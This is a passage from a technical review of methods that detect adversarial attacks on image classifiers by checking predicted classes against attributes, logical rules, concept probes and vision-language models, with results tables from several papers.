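Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP with several main classifiers. The table shows two of them, one trained normally and one adversarially trained with a bound of 8 brightness levels. The sticker test used 40 stop signs, with the stickers added digitally. The fog and JPEG attacks search for the fog pattern or compression error that does the most damage, while the contrast change involves no adversary.

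| Test | Ordinary classifier | With KEMLP | Adversarially trained | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| L∞ bound of 8 levels | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| L∞ bound of 16 levels | 13.5% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| L∞ bound of 32 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial fog, stronger setting | 34.2% | 62.8% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
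| Adversarial JPEG, stronger setting | 27.0% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 68.7% |
| Contrast change | 57.6% | 72.4% | 32.0% | 66.7% |

The best argument for the rules is that KEMLP improved both classifiers against every kind of attack tested. Adversarial training alone helped against the L∞ attacks it was designed to resist but made the classifier less accurate against fog. On unaltered signs, KEMLP lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point and raised the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy.

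Gürel and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but they are gray-box because the adversary attacked only the main classifier. GrabCut and the edge filter have no usable gradients, so a standard gradient attack cannot pass through the whole system. The researchers instead trained a network to imitate KEMLP's answers and attacked that network. When KEMLP used the ordinary classifier, it classified 76% of the resulting images correctly at 8 levels, but the imitation attack was also milder on the classifier alone, which scored 61%.

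The sensors performed worse even though the attack did not target them. If perturbations of 32 levels had left them unaffected, KEMLP should have recovered far more than 26% of the signs. The assumption that sensors work equally well on attacked images therefore fails under strong perturbations.

The share of flipped training answers also differs between tests. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values and report the best for each test, which was 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for the L∞, fog and JPEG attacks, and 0.2 for natural corruptions. As with β in AmI, an operator could not tune this value to each attack. With the share fixed at 0.5, they still found consistent improvements across 46 attacks and corruptions. For all seven main classifiers, the accuracies on unaltered signs are identical to two decimals at 0.2 and 0.8. These accuracies may come from a single setting, in which case it is unknown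 how much relying heavily on the sensors lowers accuracy on unaltered signs.

### From correcting a decision to flagging it

KEMLP outputs a corrected class but does not flag adversarial inputs. The simplest way to turn it into a detector is to flag an image whenever the corrected class differs from the main classifier's. Gürel and colleagues do not report detection rates for this method, but the accuracies they report limit what those rates could be.

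The ordinary classifier misread 38 of the 40 stop signs with stickers, while KEMLP read 35 of the 40 correctly, so KEMLP corrected at least 33 of the 38 errors. If a disagreement between the two counts as a detection, the detection rate is at least 87%. The same reasoning gives a rate of at least 50% at an L∞ bound of 8 levels and at least 23% at 32 levels. On unaltered signs, the two answers can differ only when one of them is wrong, so the false positive rate would be between 1.1% and 2.3% if the published accuracy applies to the setting in use.

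A more sensitive detector would add up the weights of the broken rules and flag the image if the sum exceeded a threshold. In the example with invented weights, the altered speed-limit sign breaks a preventive rule worth 2.5. A threshold of 2 would flag it even if the classifier's own weight were 4 and the system kept its wrong answer. As in UnMask, the detector can use evidence against the wrong class without identifying the right one.

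### Rejecting labels that contradict each other

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) built a detector of this kind in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*. Their classifier scores each label separately between 0 and 1, so one image can be both "cat" and "animal". Attributes such as "lays eggs" or "wheel" are additional labels. The system can hide these attributes from the user and show only the main class.

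A rule becomes a penalty through a simple conversion that multiplies scores. For "if A and B, then C", the penalty is A·B·(1 − C), which is large only when A and B are high and C is low. The constraint loss for an image x is the weighted sum over all the rules:

φ(x) = Σ μ_h · penalty_h(x)

The detector rejects the image if φ(x) > τ. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold τ so that the detector rejects about 10% of a validation set. They can also add the constraint loss to the training objective, with a weight λ, to train the classifier to satisfy the rules.

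Their standard example has four rules: cats are animals, motorbikes are vehicles, no vehicle is an animal, and every image shows at least one cat, animal, motorbike or vehicle. The scores below are invented, and every rule has weight 1.

| Image | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbike, unaltered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Motorbike, attack on "cat" and "motorbike" only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
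| Motorbike, attack on all four labels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects the careless attack, mostly because labeling the input "cat" but not "animal" adds 0.81 to the sum. It accepts the thorough attack, whose labels are all wrong but consistent with one another.

The method works only if the classifier breaks the rules on some inputs. Training enforces the rules only around the training images, so a perturbation that moves an image away from them can produce conflicting labels. If the classifier satisfied the rules equally well near the training images and far from them, which Melacci and colleagues call strong pairing, the constraint loss could not distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. For example, a network built so that "cat" always implied "animal" could still mistake a motorbike for a cat, and this check would not detect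 the error.

They tested three image collections:

- ANIMALS has 33 labels, seven of them species, with rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird".
- CIFAR-100 has 100 specific classes and 20 general ones, and its rules mostly state which specific class belongs to which general one.
- PASCAL-Part has 20 objects and 44 parts. A motorbike must have a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle, and a handlebar must belong to a bicycle or a motorbike.

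Melacci and colleagues' own attack, MKA, lowers the score of the weakest correct label and raises that of the strongest wrong one. When the adversary knows the rules, MKA also minimises α·φ, where α sets the weight given to consistency. They ran MKA without the rules on a separately trained copy of the classifier, and with the rules on the classifier itself. They also attacked the classifier with APGD-CE and APGD-T, two refined versions of projected gradient descent, without using the rules. APGD-T aims at specific wrong classes.

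The table gives the results for the fine-tuned classifier trained with the rules. A rejection counts as a success on attacked images and as an error on unaltered ones.

| Attack | Adversary has the classifier | Adversary has the rules | ANIMALS, no rejection | ANIMALS, with rejection | CIFAR-100, no rejection | CIFAR-100, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.1% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
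| MKA | no | no | 76.7% | 98.3% | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| APGD-T | yes | no | 18.0% | 97.3% | 28.3% | 41.1% |
| APGD-CE | yes | no | 51.1% | 66.6% | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| MKA | yes | yes | 31.7% | 60.7% | 31.4% | 37.6% |

The check works well on ANIMALS against an adversary who has neither the classifier nor the rules. If both columns refer to the same attacked images, it rejected 93% of those that the classifier got wrong, but only 42% when the adversary had both. On CIFAR-100, the figures were only 18% and 9%, respectively. Melacci and colleagues found that a successful attack there often changed the general class along with the specific one, so the two stayed consistent. Sitawarin and colleagues saw the same in their segmenter, where whole sets of parts changed together.

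These rates are for small perturbations, with L₂ bounds of 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.03 on a 32 × 32 colour image allows a typical change of about a seventh of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows the rules always escapes detection if the bound is large enough.

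Melacci and colleagues regard an adversary who knows the rules as unlikely in many practical settings, and leave open how hard it would be to infer them. But the rules for PASCAL-Part are common knowledge, and anyone could guess that one of them links motorbikes to wheels. Keeping the rules secret may not help much anyway. APGD-CE, an attack that does not use the rules, left 33% of the ANIMALS images misclassified and unflagged, compared with 39% for MKA with full knowledge. On CIFAR-100, both left 62%. Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE pushes images into regions where the classifier is confidently wrong and the labels happen to agree.

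For PASCAL-Part, the dataset closest to UnMask's, Melacci and colleagues show the results only as curves. Rejection outperformed the classifier alone, but it worked better when the classifier had not been trained on the rules. The parts are hard to recognise, and the researchers believe false detections harmed the training.

### Missing and mistaken rules

Melacci and colleagues also tested their method with incomplete and incorrect rules. When they deleted every ANIMALS rule that mentioned mammals or birds, rejection still helped against an adversary without the rules, though less than with the full set. It also helped when they corrupted four rules or added four false ones, because the constraint loss sums over all the rules and the correct ones partly make up for the others. The most harmful change was to loosen four conclusions, such as changing "it is a zebra" to "it is a zebra or a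 tiger". A real zebra still satisfies the loosened rule, but the rule is no longer violated when an attack makes the classifier label the zebra a tiger.

A program can also learn rules from data. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) extracted logical constraints from records of network intrusions and phishing. Up to 82% of the adversarial inputs made by projected gradient descent violated these constraints. In such data, the value of one measured feature often limits the value of another. Pixels rarely constrain each other so strictly, so an image detector has to apply its rules to attributes that a network has inferred.

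### Rules about whole scenes

Rules can also link the objects in a scene. For example, a program could compare the number of faces with the number of people detected. More faces than people suggests that an attack has hidden somebody, but fewer faces proves nothing, since someone may be facing away. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, replace written rules with a language model. Their program turns an object detector's output into an artificial sentence, in which each word stands for an object and its rough position. It then hides one word at a time, has the model predict it from the rest, and marks the image as adversarial if the predictions differ greatly from the detections. In tests on two large photograph collections, with attacks that relabelled, hid or invented objects, the AUC was above 0.72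 in most cases, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The attacks targeted the object detector and not the language model. Yin and colleagues claim only that most attacks disturb the context. An attack that changes a bus at a traffic light into a lorry, or removes one pedestrian from a crowd, may leave an ordinary street scene, and a photograph of one object has no context to check.

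## Attributes predicted by the classifier or by a vision-language model

Building a separate sensor for each border and symbol, as in KEMLP, takes far more work than reading attributes from the features a classifier already computes or using a general model trained on images and captions. But the classifier also predicts the class from its own features, so a perturbation can change the class and the attributes together, leaving them in agreement.

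### Attributes that follow the wrong class

Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, measured how far predicted attributes move when an attack changes the class. They used three image collections in which people had listed the attributes of every class:

| Collection | Images | Classes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA) | 37,322 | 50 | 85 |
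| Large Attribute Dataset (LAD) | 78,017 | 230 | 359 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) | 11,788 | 200 | 312 |

A ResNet-152 turns the image x into features θ(x), and a learned matrix W turns these into predicted attributes, a = θ(x)W. The predicted class is the one whose listed attributes are nearest to a. Training adjusts W so that the true class scores higher than the wrong ones by a margin.

The attack applied the fast gradient sign method repeatedly, with L∞ bounds of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12. It targeted only the network's ordinary softmax output, but the predicted attributes also changed because W computes them from the features the attack disturbed. In one example, the network mistakes a painted bunting, which has a blue head and a red belly, for a herring gull, and the predicted attributes change to a white head and a white belly. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

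| | Blue head | Red belly | White head | White belly | Distance to bunting | Distance to gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunting, as listed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gull, as listed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Photograph of a bunting, unaltered | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.70 |
| The same photograph, attacked | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The attributes have moved by 0.95, which is less than half the distance between the two classes but enough to change the decision. Gulshad and colleagues also found that on AwA and LAD, the attributes usually moved less than the distance between the true class and the wrong one. On CUB, where all the classes are birds, the shift was similar to that distance. The researchers measured only the 20% of attributes that changed most, which makes the shift look larger relative to the distance between the classes.

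For most attacked images, the predicted attributes were closer to the wrong class's attribute list than to the true class's. This largely restates the misclassification that Gulshad and colleagues use it to explain, because the model always picks the class whose list is closest to the predicted attributes.

A check that compared the class with these attributes would find that "gull" and "white head" agree. However, the attacked photograph's attributes fit the gull less well (0.75) than the unaltered photograph's attributes fit the bunting (0.32), so a detector could flag images whose attributes match no class closely. The results suggest that this would work better on AwA and LAD than on CUB, but Gulshad and colleagues did not test it. An attack that continued after the class had changed could also evade such a detector by making the attributes match the new class more closely.

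After adversarial training, when the network classified an attacked image correctly, the predicted attributes were again close to those of the true class, but when it was still wrong, they shifted much as they had before. On AwA, accuracy under the strongest untargeted attack rose from about 5% to about 83%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 93% to about 89%. The 83% may overstate the retrained network's robustness, because Gulshad and colleagues seem to have tested it on images made to fool the original network.

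### Computing the class from the attributes

A concept bottleneck model builds this agreement into its design ("concept" is the usual term for an attribute in this literature). One network predicts the attributes, ĉ = g(x), and a second, usually simple, model computes the class from them alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). The attribute model of Gulshad and colleagues has this form, where f picks the class whose attribute list is nearest to ĉ. A person can see which attributes led to a decision and correct a wrongly predicted attribute to get a new decision.

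Computing the class from the predicted attributes alone also leaves a consistency check with nothing independent to compare. Let T be any test that takes the class ŷ and the predicted attributes ĉ as inputs. Because ŷ = f(ĉ), the result is T(f(ĉ), ĉ), which depends only on ĉ. If an attacked photograph of a bunting produces the same ĉ as an unaltered photograph of a gull, T must give the same result for both. T can still flag an attribute list that matches no class, like the halfway one in the table, but it cannot detect a plausible list that is wrong for the image.

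A bottleneck might still make the decision harder for an attack to change. On CUB, the attribute model was about 30% more accurate than the softmax classifier under a small untargeted perturbation, while on AwA and LAD the two were about equal. But the attacks were designed to fool the softmax classifier, so the comparison shows only that some of them did not transfer to the attribute model.

Sitawarin and colleagues' part-based classifier is a bottleneck model that uses a part map instead of an attribute list. It is a better test because they attacked the whole model. It was harder to fool than an ordinary network of similar accuracy, but still far from reliable under attack.

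A check needs a second source of attributes to find a disagreement. Gulshad and colleagues used a separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on another collection of photographs, though their aim was to explain decisions, not to detect attacks. They took the attributes that had changed most under attack and looked for them in the detector's output.

In a photograph of a strawberry that the attacked network classified as a mango, the detector did not find the attributes typical of a mango. In photographs of birds, it still found attributes that the true and the wrong species share, such as a long tail. A consistency check would rely on this pattern, but these are selected examples. Gulshad and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed attributes in unaltered photographs, which would largely determine the false positive rate.

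### Rules about a network's hidden layers

A classifier that was not built around attributes may still represent some of them in its hidden layers. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose reading them with probes. A probe is a small linear classifier that learns to predict one concept from the activations of a hidden layer, while the network itself stays unchanged. With these extra outputs, one can write rules that link concepts to classes, such as

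red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

Dankworth and Schwalbe call such a rule, or several joined by "and", a concept-based property. They define a failure as a small change to an input that makes the property false, whether or not the class changes. This covers cases that the usual definition of an adversarial input leaves out. For example, after an attack, the network may still output "stop sign" even though its hidden layers no longer register an octagon. The decision is correct, but it breaks the rule that a sign without an octagon is not a stop sign.

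The new definition also excludes many ordinary attacks. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that an attack may turn off "stop sign" by turning off the concept "red". The rule above then remains true because its left side is false. This is a serious problem for a detector that relies on the probes, since the classifier misreads the sign without breaking any rule.

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title, tested the idea on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. It used projected gradient descent for two attacks, one to break as many rules as possible and one to satisfy as many as possible. Neither attack aimed directly at a wrong class. The second attack was meant as a control, but it is more informative for detection. The table shows the results for traffic signs before any adversarial training.

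| Network | Rules satisfied, unaltered | Rules satisfied, rule-breaking attack | Rules satisfied, rule-satisfying attack | Misclassified, rule-satisfying attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 93.7% | 21.2% | 98.2% | 86.5% |
| M3 | 93.8% | 85.0% | 99.3% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-8 | 94.1% | 60.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 91.0% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision Transformer | 82.7% | 27.2% | 99.7% | 100% |

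Under the rule-satisfying attack, the networks misclassified most or all of the signs, but their outputs satisfied the rules more often than on unaltered signs. A detector that counted rule violations would therefore have found more in the unaltered signs than in the attacked ones.

Several features of the experiment exaggerate this result. The perturbation bound was 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels out of 255, whereas most attacks on photographs use 8 or 16. The rules cover only eight of the 43 kinds of sign, so an attack can satisfy them all by making the network assign a sign to one of the other classes and predict that its concepts are absent. One of the rules is also wrong. It defines a no-entry sign as a white circle with a red border, but every speed-limit sign fits that definition too. A network that correctly identifies a speed-limit sign and its attributes therefore breaks the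 rule, which lowers the scores for unaltered signs.

The result was different for the digits, where the rules cover all ten classes. Four of the five networks satisfied fewer rules under the rule-satisfying attack than on unaltered digits. The differences were only about two to four percentage points, which is too small for a sensitive detector.

The quality of the probes also matters. On real signs, an octagon always comes with the word "STOP", so a probe for one could learn to detect the other instead. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues avoided this by training the probes on 7,227 artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. On held-out artificial signs, the probes recognised shapes and colours almost perfectly. For symbols, the average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only between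 0.22 and 0.65, depending on the network.

Adversarial training changed the hidden layers but not the probes, which made some of the probes useless. In VGG-16, the F1 score for symbols fell from 0.65 to about 0.01. Yet the share of satisfied rules rose from 91% to about 96% on unaltered signs, so a high share does not show that the probes detect the concepts correctly. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues warn that a rule is trivially satisfied if the network never detects the concepts on its left side, and they do not use this share as a main measure.

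They trained the classifier on rule-breaking inputs to improve it. This made it much more robust against ordinary PGD, though usually less so than training on PGD itself. They do not report detection rates.

### Describing a network's features in words

Probes need labelled examples of every concept. A vision-language model such as CLIP can replace them with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. If v is the vector of an image and t that of a text, the usual measure of how well they match is the cosine of the angle between them:

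s = v·t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

To test for wheels, a program can check whether the image scores higher with the text "has wheels" than with other descriptions. Adding an attribute means writing another phrase.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal et al., 2024) uses CLIP to examine another vision network. It defines a formal language for stating rules about named concepts and uses CLIP to interpret those concepts, so nobody has to label images with them.

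*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) turns this approach into a check that runs alongside the classifier. It uses CLIP to describe the classifier's internal features in terms of concepts, and summarises the description of each input as a "semantic heatmap". The check compares a new image's heatmap with heatmaps prepared in advance from correct and incorrect decisions, and rejects the decision if the heatmap is more like those from incorrect ones. The case study uses a ResNet classifier trained on RIVAL10, a set of photographs. The check needs examples of past mistakes but no class-attribute table, and it is meant to catch faulty decisions in general, not attacks specifically.

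Both methods use CLIP only for the vocabulary to describe the classifier's own features, so CLIP doesn't independently check the image. If an attack gives a bunting the features of a gull, the description should change to match. Hu and colleagues' check could still detect an unusual combination of concepts, but like a concept bottleneck, it would miss an attack that produces a combination that looks normal for the wrong class.

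Dankworth and Schwalbe raise two further objections to Mangal and colleagues' method. Its concepts depend on similarity between text and images, which may be too imprecise to distinguish a circle from an octagon. It also uses only one layer of the network, although simple visual concepts may appear in earlier layers and fade in later ones.

### Comparing the image itself with a text

ConceptLens does give the image to a separate model. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, built it on ALBEF, a vision-language model that also has a third component for combining image and text. When the classifier returns "bird", ConceptLens pairs the image with the sentence "this is an image of a bird" and extracts three kinds of evidence:

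- the similarity of the two, s = g_v(v)ᵀ g_w(w), where v and w are the encoders' summaries of the image and the sentence, and g_v and g_w map them to vectors of 256 numbers
- the probability with which ALBEF predicts the word "bird" when the program hides it in the sentence
- a map of the image regions that ALBEF associates with the word

The detector learns what these features z look like for unaltered images, and then measures how far a new image departs from them:

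D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. ConceptLens flags an image if D is too large. It needs no adversarial inputs for training and no access to the classifier's internals.

Chang and colleagues tested ConceptLens on CIFAR-10, using attacks that did not target it. They also tried BLIP, another vision-language model, in place of ALBEF. The false positive rate was between 0.5% and 1.5% in all of these tests.

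| Attack | Detected with ALBEF | Detected with BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 levels | 100% | 99.5% |
| PGD, 8 levels | 93% | 99.5% |
| PGD, 16 levels | 100% | 100% |
| Three pixels changed | 90% | 100% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| C&W, L∞ | 66% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 52.5% | 99.5% |

(For PGD at 8 levels with ALBEF, a second set of results in the same paper gives 100%.) These are among the best figures for any detector that compares a decision with a description of the image, but the sample was small. Chang and colleagues mention 500 attacked images per attack, yet all the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a sample of 200 images. A false positive rate of 1% would then represent two images.

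It is less clear that ConceptLens works by finding a contradiction between the image and the class. With ALBEF, it was worst at detecting C&W and DeepFool, which keep the change to the image as small as possible. If it relied on a contradiction, these attacks should be among the easiest to catch, because ALBEF should still recognise a barely altered airplane, and "this is an image of a bird" should fit it badly. They may be harder to detect because they often change the class to a similar one, such as cat to dog, so the sentence is only slightly wrong.

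Another analysis by Chang and colleagues suggests that the detector also responds to the perturbation itself. They restored the correct labels of attacked images and measured the similarity again. For FGSM and PGD at 16 levels, the scores still differed clearly from those of unaltered images. Chang and colleagues conclude that large perturbations change the meaning of the image. It is more accurate to say that they change how ALBEF encodes the image, since a person would still see an airplane.

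BLIP's high detection rates for small perturbations are more consistent with a contradiction between the label and the image. Testing BLIP on unaltered images with wrong labels, and on attacked images with correct ones, would show how much the contradiction and the perturbation each contribute.

### Do more attributes help?

The sentence "this is an image of a bird" names a class but no attributes. Chang and colleagues tested whether adding attributes improved detection, using three descriptions of the class "airplane". The table leaves out the FGSM and PGD attacks, for which all three descriptions gave detection rates of at least 99.5%.

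| Attack | "airplane" | "airplane flying in the sky" | "airplane with its wings and body in the sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, L∞ | 86% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Three pixels changed | 97.5% | 95.5% | 89% |
| DeepFool | 76% | 76.5% | 81.5% |
| JSMA | 97.5% | 95% | 92% |

The longest description helped against DeepFool but did worse than the class name against the other three attacks. Detection averaged 95.7% over all ten attack settings with the class name alone, 94.8% with the sky added, and 94.7% with the wings and body added as well. Chang and colleagues suspect that such details vary more among ordinary airplanes than they change under an attack. They recommend using the class name to detect an attack and detailed attributes to explain it.

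This weakens the case for attributes more than the case for ConceptLens. With only the class name, ConceptLens in effect compares the classifier with a second, more general classifier, and any benefit comes from the second model's different training. But the test covered only one class, and wings may be only a few pixels across in CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images. The descriptions were also written for airplanes in the sky with their wings visible, so an airplane parked at a gate would match them poorly. Separate scores for "has wings" and "has a beak" might work better than one long sentence.

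A second model is useful only if an attack on the first does not affect it in the same way. Chang and colleagues' tests on vision-language models hint that ConceptLens, which is built on ALBEF, is worse at detecting attacks on ALBEF than on other models. When they used PGD with a bound of 2 levels against CLIP on a task that matches images to captions, ConceptLens detected 95% of the attacked images. When they attacked versions of ALBEF, detection fell to 81% for locating a described object and 71% for judging whether a statement fits an image. The tasks and datasets also differ, so the shared model may not be the cause. Running the same task with both ALBEF and BLIP as the detector would show whether it is.

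## What the check requires of attribute labels

Most of these checks depend on labels that people have attached to images or classes in advance. For the checks to work, the attributes must separate the classes, be visible in the image, be labeled correctly, cover what the classifier legitimately uses, and be harder for an adversary to change than the predicted class.

### Outlines, image labels and class labels

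Attribute labels come in three forms. An outline marks where an attribute is, as in the ten faces that Tao and colleagues labelled for AmI or the parts that trained UnMask's extractor. An image label records whether one photograph shows the attribute. A class label records whether the class has it, and a class-attribute table consists of class labels. Three widely used collections show how differently such labels come about:

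| | CelebA | CUB-200-2011 | Animals with Attributes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 202,599 | 11,788 | 37,322 |
| Classes | 10,177 people | 200 bird species | 50 animals |
| Attributes | 40 | 312 | 85 |
| Labels for each | image | image | class |
| Source of the labels | a professional labelling company | one crowdworker per image | earlier research on how people describe animals |

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, note that CelebA's creators published nothing about how the company labelled the attributes. For CUB, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and arranged them in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. They also had five workers mark the positions of 15 body parts in each image, and used the median position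 for each part.

The attribute table in Animals with Attributes 2 is older than the photographs. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the collection, gathered the images in 2016 but credits the table to work published in 1991 and 2006. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) report in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* that the table records how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal, so its entries do not describe any particular photograph. This greatly reduces the labelling needed, since the table's 4,250 entries cover all 37,322 images, while CUB needed 3.7 million labels for fewer than a third as many images.

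### Classes with the same attributes

Let r be the attributes that the extractor reads from an image, E_c the table's row for class c, and D(r, E_c) the score that the check computes from them. If classes a and b have the same row, then

E_a = E_b ⇒ D(r, E_a) = D(r, E_b) for every r

So if the check accepts a photograph of class a, it also accepts the photograph after an attack that changes the decision to b but leaves r unchanged. The detection rate for such attacks equals the false positive rate for class a, so the check does no better than flagging images at random. UnMask has a milder form of the same problem, with weaker detection on classes that share many parts.

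CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, has too few reliably labelled attributes to give each person a different row of attribute values. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images, and the two agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. Twelve yes-or-no attributes allow 4,096 different rows, so some of the dataset's 10,177 people must share one. Six of the twelve (glasses, hat, earrings, necklace, necktie and a slightly open mouth) can also change from one photograph to the next. The other six (male, bald, grey hair, moustache, goatee and no beard) allow at most 64 rows, which means an average of at least 159 people per row.

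Some tables record how often a class shows an attribute instead of a plain yes or no. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018), for example, describes a collection whose creators labelled 20 images per class and averaged the results. Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, calculated how well a table of this kind can separate classes if the extractor never makes a mistake. They studied zero-shot learning, in which a program has to recognise classes from descriptions without having seen examples of them. Suppose two classes are equally common, and attribute i appears in a share αᵢ of one and βᵢ of the other. The lowest error rate that any method can guarantee is

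Q = ½ · (1 − maxᵢ |βᵢ − αᵢ|)

Q is 50% when the two classes have identical rows. If the most useful attribute appears in 90% of one class and 30% of the other, Q is 20%, and adding attributes whose frequencies differ less between the classes does not lower it.

The table records how often each attribute appears in each class, but not which attributes occur together. Suppose two attributes each appear in half the images of both classes. If images of one class always show both attributes or neither, and images of the other always show exactly one, then counting the attributes identifies the class every time. The table would be the same if both classes followed the same pattern, in which case the two attributes would not help tell the classes apart.

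Real attributes may do better than this worst case. Still, Mazzetto and colleagues computed Q for pairs of classes in a collection of everyday objects and found that it was high within groups such as animals and vehicles. Two standard methods made many of their errors within these groups. Before using the detector, an operator could compute Q from the table to see which classes the detector is likely to confuse.

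### Unusual and partly hidden members of a class

A class-level table describes a typical member of the class with every part visible. Male painted buntings have a blue head and a red belly, but the females are mostly green. The table below uses shortened attribute lists and UnMask's distance d (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no match).

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Attributes found | Attributes expected | d |
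|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male painted bunting, belly and back behind a branch | painted bunting | blue head, cone-shaped beak | blue head, red belly, green back, cone-shaped beak | 0.50 |
| Female painted bunting | painted bunting | green head, yellow belly, green back, cone-shaped beak | blue head, red belly, green back, cone-shaped beak | 0.67 |
| Male painted bunting, attacked | indigo bunting | blue head, red belly, green back, cone-shaped beak | blue head, blue belly, blue back, cone-shaped beak | 0.67 |

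The classifier is right about the first two birds and wrong about the third, but any threshold that catches the attack also flags the female.

Researchers who use CUB often create this problem themselves by turning its image labels into class labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the usual procedure, which is a majority vote. If more than half of the crow images are labeled as having black wings, every crow image gets that label. The vote was meant to remove noise, since the crowdworkers were not bird experts and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous. The paper then dropped attributes that too few species had, leaving 112 of the 312.

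Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the class labels matched the original image labels in only about 82% of cases. Agreement was still only 84% among the labels workers were most certain of, so doubtful labels are not the main cause of the disagreement. They attribute it to hidden parts, differences within a species (for instance between the sexes) and mistakes by individual workers.

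At 82% agreement, even an extractor that read every photograph exactly as the worker did would contradict the class labels on about 20 of the 112 attributes. This matters more when classes have similar labels. If the contradictions fall at random and an attack changes the decision to a species whose class labels differ from the true species' on 10 attributes, the average number of contradictions rises from 20 to about 27. To keep false positives near 5%, the check has to tolerate about 27 contradictions, so it misses roughly half of these attacks. If the labels differ on 30 attributes, the average rises to 39 and the check catches nearly all of these attacks. Real contradictions are less evenly spread, because a hidden tail affects every tail attribute at once, and this makes a good threshold harder to find.

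A check can avoid penalising hidden parts if the labels distinguish "absent" from "not visible". CUB records this distinction in a certainty score, and Wu and colleagues propose a third value for CelebA, for cases like a microphone covering a singer's mouth. If the check ignored hidden attributes, the half-hidden bunting would have a distance of 0. But an attack could then make the extractor report most attributes as hidden, leaving nothing to contradict the decision. The check would need a minimum number of visible attributes, and a rule for images that have fewer.

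The female bunting needs a different remedy, such as a separate row for each sex or a row that allows either head colour. But allowing more colours makes the row fit more species. Melacci and colleagues saw the same effect when they loosened a rule to "it is a zebra or a tiger" and the rule no longer caught zebras labelled as tigers.

Another option is to estimate image labels from class labels. *Learning Image-Specific Attributes by Hyperbolic Neighborhood Graph Propagation* (Xu, Tsang and colleagues, 2019) does this by linking images that have similar network features and reversing an image's attribute label if it conflicts with its neighbours' labels. With the corrected labels, the paper's zero-shot classifier reached 70.6% on Animals with Attributes 2, compared with 68.4% for the best other method listed. The drawback for a detector is that features people cannot perceive may influence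 the corrections, because the images are linked by network features.

### Labels that people disagree about

Wu and colleagues also had two people agree on the correct label for at least 500 images with each original value of the twelve consistent attributes. The table compares some of their results. They did not estimate error rates for the last three attributes in the table because the annotators agreed on them too rarely.

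| Attribute | Images on which two annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 | Errors among "yes" labels | Errors among "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 2% | 21% |
| Bald | 18 | 43% | 0.4% |
| No beard | 34 | 1% | 39% |
| Necklace | 49 | 56% | 5% |
| Oval face | 466 | – | – |
| Pointy nose | 490 | – | – |
| High cheekbones | 512 | – | – |
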